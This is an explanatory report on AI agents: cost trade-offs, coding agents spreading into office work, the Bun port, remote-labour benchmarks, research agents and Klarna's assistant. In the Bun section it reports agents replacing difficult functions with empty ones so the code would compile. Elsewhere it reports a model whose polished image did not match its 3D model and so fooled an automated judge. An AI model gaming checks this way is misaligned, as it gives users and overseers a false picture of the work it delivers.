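Belcak and colleagues argued in 2025 that small specialised models suffice for most of the steps in an agent's work. Much of that work is repetitive, like extracting an order number or filling in a form, and a business gains nothing by using a model with abilities these tasks don't need. Results from the million-move puzzle support this argument. Small models made about as few errors per move as more advanced reasoning models, and GPT-4.1 mini had by far the lowest projected cost of the commercial models considered. A more expensive reasoning model would have cost more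 even if it had made no mistakes.

Whether small models save money on ordinary work depends on how the work is checked. Suppose a small model costs 1 cent per step and gets 95% of steps right, while a large one costs 10 cents per step and gets 99.5% right. The job has 20 steps, and having an employee check the final result costs $6. If the result is wrong, the agents redo the whole job.

| Agents | Whole job succeeds | Cost per accepted job |
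|---|---|---|
| Small model, no checks between steps | 36% | $17.29 |
| Large model, no checks between steps | 90% | $8.84 |
| Small model, free checks that catch 90% of errors | 86% | $7.18 |
| Small model, free checks that catch 13% of errors | 41% | $15.20 |

The small model is the better choice only if a good, low-cost check follows each step. A program can check an order number by looking it up in the database, but it can't easily check a judgement about which creditors have a valid claim. The shop might therefore use small models for lookups and forms and a large one for the judgement.

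Teams that mix stronger and weaker models have not done especially well so far. Kim and colleagues tested 13 such combinations on web research. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model, while decentralised ones scored 2 points higher. In centralised teams, the quality of the agents doing the work mattered more than the quality of the manager, which weakens the case for putting one strong model in charge of many cheap ones. But none of the weaker models was specially trained for its role, so this was not a fair test of specialisation.

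The opposing view is that a business should give one strong model the whole budget. The results from Tran and Kiela and from Sourati and colleagues support this for questions that a strong model can handle alone. The puzzle result supports using small models for long, repetitive jobs with known steps. No experiment here has compared narrow agents from different suppliers with one strong model on the same long business job at the same total cost, which would be the most direct test of the forecast.

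### When to expect a combination to work

A forecaster or a business can ask these questions about a proposed system of agents:

- Can the parts proceed without each other's unfinished results? Looking up 400 orders passes this test, but sharing out a limited refund budget doesn't.
- Can someone write down what each part has to deliver before the work starts? If the steps only become clear along the way, the system also needs an agent that can plan, and someone has to test that ability separately.
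- Why does a single agent fail at the job? A team is more likely to help if the agent runs out of time, has too much to read or skips the evidence than if it lacks the skill.
- How many planted errors does the check catch, and how many correct results does it reject? A check that uses a database or runs a test is more likely to be independent than one that asks the same model again.
- Do the agents make the same mistakes? If two agents are each wrong on 5% of steps, independent errors would coincide on 0.25% of them. If both are wrong on 2.5%, voting and retries will help far less than the arithmetic suggests.
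- Is the result worth the extra cost? In the October 2026 study, orchestration multiplied the cost per task by 1.7 to 4, so the price of a single agent is a poor guide to the price of a team.
- Does the team beat the best single agent with the same tools and the same total budget? The comparison has to use the newest model available, because a team built to make up for an older model's weaknesses may do worse than a new model working alone.

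## Checking whether coding agents have widened into general ones

A shop that wants AI to handle more than refunds could connect several narrow agents or give one agent new kinds of work. Coding agents are the best test of the second approach, because companies built them for programmers and people now also use them to make spreadsheets, videos and floor plans.

### From completing lines to office work

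GitHub Copilot, which appeared in 2021, suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed, and the programmer accepted or rejected each suggestion. It was not yet an agent, because it couldn't run anything or see the results.

The next step was repairing whole projects. SWE-bench, the October 2023 benchmark from which SWE-bench Verified was later drawn, gives a model a bug report from a real Python project and runs hidden tests on its fix. Claude 2, the best model at the time, solved 1.96% of the tasks. It had to write each fix in one attempt, using only the report and some files picked by a search program. In 2024 a Princeton team built SWE-agent, a scaffold that let a model search the project, edit files, run code and read the error messages. GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.5% of the tasks with this scaffold and 1.3% without it. The model was the same, so the whole gain came from the tools and the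 chance to revise a fix after seeing the results.

Later gains probably came more from the models. The Princeton team's simpler successor to SWE-agent, which is about a hundred lines of Python with only a command line as a tool, scored above 65% on SWE-bench Verified.

Agents that run for hours also needed changes to the scaffold and supervision. A long session produces more text than a model can read at once. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, used to compress earlier work into a summary that could leave out why a fix had failed. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced notes that carry over from one stretch of work to the next, and the agent can search the earlier text. People also stopped approving every command, most visibly when Claude Code made its automated check the default in August 2026.

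In January 2026 Anthropic released Cowork, which applies the same kind of agent to a folder of ordinary documents. If a user asks for an expense report, the agent can list the files, read the receipts, write a short program to add them up and save a spreadsheet. Programmers were already using agents that work in the same loop of files, commands and code.

| Step | Main change | Who checks the work |
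|---|---|---|
| Completing lines | A model trained on code | A programmer, line by line |
| Repairing projects | Tools and scaffold | Tests, then a programmer |
| Running for hours | Better models, longer memory, fewer approvals | Tests and automated checks, then a programmer |
| Office work | New files and applications, same loop | A user who may only see the finished document |

The last row is a bigger change than it looks, because a programmer can read an agent's code and run tests on it, while an office worker who can't program has to judge an agent's spreadsheet by its contents.

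### Porting Bun in eleven days

The port of Bun shows how far a coding agent can go when the conditions suit it. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, and its command-line tool has over 22 million downloads a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. In Zig, programmers must release memory explicitly, and Bun leaked memory or crashed when they got this wrong. Rust prevents many of these mistakes by refusing to compile the code or by releasing the memory automatically.

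| | |
|---|---|
| Original program | 535,496 lines in 1,448 files |
| Time from start to merging | 11 days |
| Workflows | About 50 |
| Agents at once | About 64 at the peak |
| Cost at list prices | About $165,000 |
| Known regressions by 8 July | 19, all fixed |
| Sumner's estimate without AI | Three engineers for about a year |

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude wrote up the results as a guide. He then tried the method on three files. For each file, one agent translated the code, two others looked for faults, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewing agents saw the changes but not the first agent's reasoning, and were instructed to assume the code was wrong.

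After the agents had translated every file, the code had about 16,000 compiler errors. They fixed these, then worked through the failing tests until Bun's entire test suite passed on all six platforms.

Sumner rarely fixed code by hand. He watched the workflows, read their output and had Claude change the instructions when something went wrong. Early on, agents sharing one copy of the project ran commands that overwrote each other's work, so he banned those commands. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced difficult functions with empty ones. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

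The port was closer to thousands of short tasks than to one long task. Three years of engineering is roughly 6,000 hours, far beyond any time horizon METR has measured, but the old program specified exactly what the new one had to do. The tests, which made over a million checks, were written in a third language and worked on both versions. Few jobs come with such a complete specification and set of tests. For example, a shop that asked an agent to design a better refund policy would have no old version to match and no test to run.

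Even so, 19 faults got past the tests and the reviewers. Several involved code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, an instruction that always ran in Zig disappeared from the finished Rust program, which broke part of a tool for web developers. The count covers less than two months, all before the general release, so it may have risen since.

Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5. His cost figure excludes his own time and the work after the merge, including 11 rounds of security review. Some outside evidence suggests that the result works. Willison (2026) found an unreleased version number of Bun in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's claim that Claude Code users were already running the Rust version.

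The price is already falling. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If cached input costs a tenth as much as uncached input, the port's tokens would now cost about $132,000.

### Much more code, slightly more software

The Bun port ended in a product that people use, but more code doesn't always lead to more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, comparing those who had adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. They counted commits, which are saved changes to a project.

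| Tools adopted so far | Increase in commits |
|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 40% |
| Plus interactive agents | 140% |
| Plus autonomous agents | 180% |

Because the increases are cumulative, interactive agents raised commits by about 71% over autocomplete (2.4 / 1.4), and autonomous agents raised them by another 17% (2.8 / 2.4). Moving from autocomplete to an interactive agent therefore increased commits more than letting the agent work alone did.

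Releases, the finished versions that developers publish, rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human work that AI did not speed up. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A simple model shows what this implies. If coding and human work matter equally:

> Output = (½ × coding⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

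Multiplying coding by 2.8 while human work stays the same raises output by 24%, and even unlimited coding would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, but the model explains how a very large increase in code can produce a modest increase in software. It also means a forecaster can't treat an agent's total output as progress towards replacing the team.

Demirer and colleagues also found a moderate increase in new apps on four marketplaces, but no increase in total usage. The usage result is weaker evidence against the agents, because people have limited time for apps and a good new one may take users from an old one.

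Review is one of the human bottlenecks. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company that told its developers to double their output. Developers submit changes as pull requests, which a colleague normally reviews before they become part of the program. Pull requests per developer nearly doubled, but this took ten months. The extra ones were larger than before and included a higher proportion of new features and bug fixes, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. Working more days explains at most a fifth of the gain.

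Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests. Automated review soon covered more pull requests than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The company didn't assign the tools at random, so keen developers may account for part of the gain.

The evidence from outside that company is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations working on AI. By the end of the period, at least 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such traces, and the median gap in review rates between the two groups was 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so it may depend more on which contributors use AI than on how reviewers treat AI-written code. The review rate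 for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators" fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use.

### How much work outside code can the agents do?

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index* (RLI) is the most demanding broad test of whether coding agents can do other work. It consists of 240 projects from the freelance platform Upwork, including animations, architectural drawings, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human experts compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the agent passes if its work is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it.

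The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the July 2026 tests used ordinary coding agents. Claude models ran in Claude Code and OpenAI models ran in Codex, and the main addition was a tool for seeing the screen and using a mouse and keyboard. The agents had a computer with more than 30 professional programs. The July scores are therefore direct evidence of how well coding agents do work other than coding.

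The November scores come from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news article.

| Published | Agent's model | Projects that passed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus, the best at launch | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
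| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The best agent passed about six projects in 2025 and 99 in November 2026. Not all of this improvement came from better models. At launch, agents could spend up to $30 on a project. By July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and a second agent criticised the work until the first had improved it. The jump from Fable 5.1 to 5.2 more likely came from the model, if the testers ran both the same way.

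The Center for AI Safety says that the score is doubling every three months and that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. The doubling rate fits the data, but the score can double only once more without passing 100%. The index also leaves out projects that require talking to the client, which excludes customer service and a large part of most office jobs. A client who got work of this quality would still reject about three of every five deliverables, and somebody would have to check which ones were acceptable.

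AI is not yet good at judging whether agents' work is acceptable. An automated judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human experts passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom that didn't match its crude 3D model. A judge had to open the 3D model to notice the mismatch. Estimates of agents' breadth that rely on AI judges may therefore be far too high, although the automated judge ranked the AI models in nearly the right order.

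Agents score much higher on GDPval, OpenAI's test of work from 44 occupations, than on RLI, although the work sounds similar. In GDPval, experts compare an agent's document, spreadsheet or presentation with a professional's, without knowing which is which. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of these comparisons, but the same model passed only 2.5% of the RLI projects. Both tests count matching a professional as success, so the gap probably comes mainly from the kind of work. GDPval's tasks mostly end in office documents, while many RLI projects need drawings, videos or several files that must be consistent with each other.

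Agents have also clearly improved at operating ordinary software. OSWorld, a 2024 benchmark, uses a program to check whether the computer is in the right state after the agent finishes. At first, the best agent completed about 12% of tasks, while people completed 72%. GPT-6 Astra scored 87% on *cua-speedrun*, but that score isn't directly comparable because the tasks are different.

Neither RLI nor GDPval tests a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect models with higher scores to be more useful, but argue that the tasks are too well-defined and self-contained for high scores to indicate full automation. A later test by the same institute, Epoch AI, supports their argument. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including Fable 5.2, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met its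 standard for an employee.

Individual demonstrations can make the agents look more general than this. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year. It considered 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for equipment salespeople, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. That is a remarkably wide range of work for an agent descended from a coding tool. But a business plan and some first issues don't show that the business would earn the money, and Mollick concludes that the model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

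### The engineering worked and the research didn't

AI research is a useful intermediate case, because much of it is programming but the goal is to discover something. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for computing. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as if for a leading conference.

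The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the colleagues the team surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, but this didn't happen. Yet both papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents began with sensible ideas but gave up on them after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the faults the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study.

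Coding skill therefore carried over to research, but only to the part that resembles coding. An agent can see from a program's output that it has crashed, but not whether the research question is still worth another three days of work.

The graders may have been harsher because they had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that AI had written the papers. Two papers are also a tiny sample. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex failed in nearly all the same ways, so the scaffold is unlikely to be the cause of the failures. A newer model might do better, since Fable 5.2 passes about five times as many RLI projects as Opus 4.8 did.

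### Klarna's assistant grew without widening much

Companies started using agents for customer service earlier than for most other work, and made larger claims about them. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its assistant, built with OpenAI, had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of its customer-service chats. Klarna equated this to the work of 700 full-time employees. It also said customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human staff, and that the average time to deal with a request had fallen from 11 minutes to under two.

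Klarna reported these figures itself, and some are easy to misread. The "700" is a number of chats converted into an equivalent number of staff, not a count of people who lost their jobs. If the assistant took the easier requests, its two minutes aren't comparable with the 11 minutes people needed for a mix of easy and difficult ones.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. It also kept the assistant, which it said in November 2025 was doing the work of 853 employees. The assistant was handling more customer service, with people available for the rest, but this gives no sign that it had learned to run Klarna's accounts or negotiate with its suppliers.

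The underlying model was general from the start, but the assistant can only look up payments and process returns until Klarna connects other systems and decides what it may change in them. Each new ability also puts customers' money at risk. Klarna has no equivalent of a test suite to catch errors, because a customer who gets a polite wrong answer may leave without complaining. Klarna had little reason to extend the assistant beyond customer service, though it did have a reason to make it better at that job.

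### Why did coding agents spread and customer-service agents stay put?

**Code is a general way of acting on a computer.** An agent that can write and run programs can convert a file, search a thousand documents or analyse sales without anyone building a tool for each job. Mollick's agent turned a small light-up keyboard into a games console by reading the code of the programs that controlled it. A refund agent deliberately limited to three approved tools can't improvise like this. This explains why Claude Code was easier to reuse than Klarna's assistant. Agents with this freedom can still fail, as the research agents did when they could run any experiment they liked and chose poor ones. Code alone also wasn't enough for the RLI tests, where the testers had to add the ability to see and use a screen.

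**Coding is easy to check, so it is easy to train for.** An AI company can have a model attempt a programming task thousands of times and reward the attempts that pass the tests. This is a good explanation of why code came first and why the Bun port succeeded where the research failed. It is a weaker explanation of why the best RLI score rose from 2.5% to 41.3%, because no program can reliably grade that work. Companies may now train on such work with human or AI graders, but if so, the need for automatic tests limits training less than it once did.

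**Only the general parts of a coding agent carry over to the next job.** Sumner used about 50 workflows and a translation guide to port Bun. The next job will reuse the model and the basic loop, but nobody will need the Bun workflows or guide. If this explanation is right, a better model should improve many kinds of work at once, and Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) found roughly that in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from across the economy. Progress was mostly broad and continuous, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks. They studied only tasks that a language model could plausibly attempt, so the finding is little evidence about meetings, physical work or anything else outside text.

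The third explanation best accounts for the breadth of today's agents, and the other two help explain why that breadth came through coding tools. All three suggest that the shop's refund agent is more likely to be replaced one day by a general agent that also handles deliveries and invoices than to become general itself. The shop can keep its written refund policy, its limits on what an agent may do, and a set of past requests with known answers. It can use those requests to test the replacement before letting it pay anyone.
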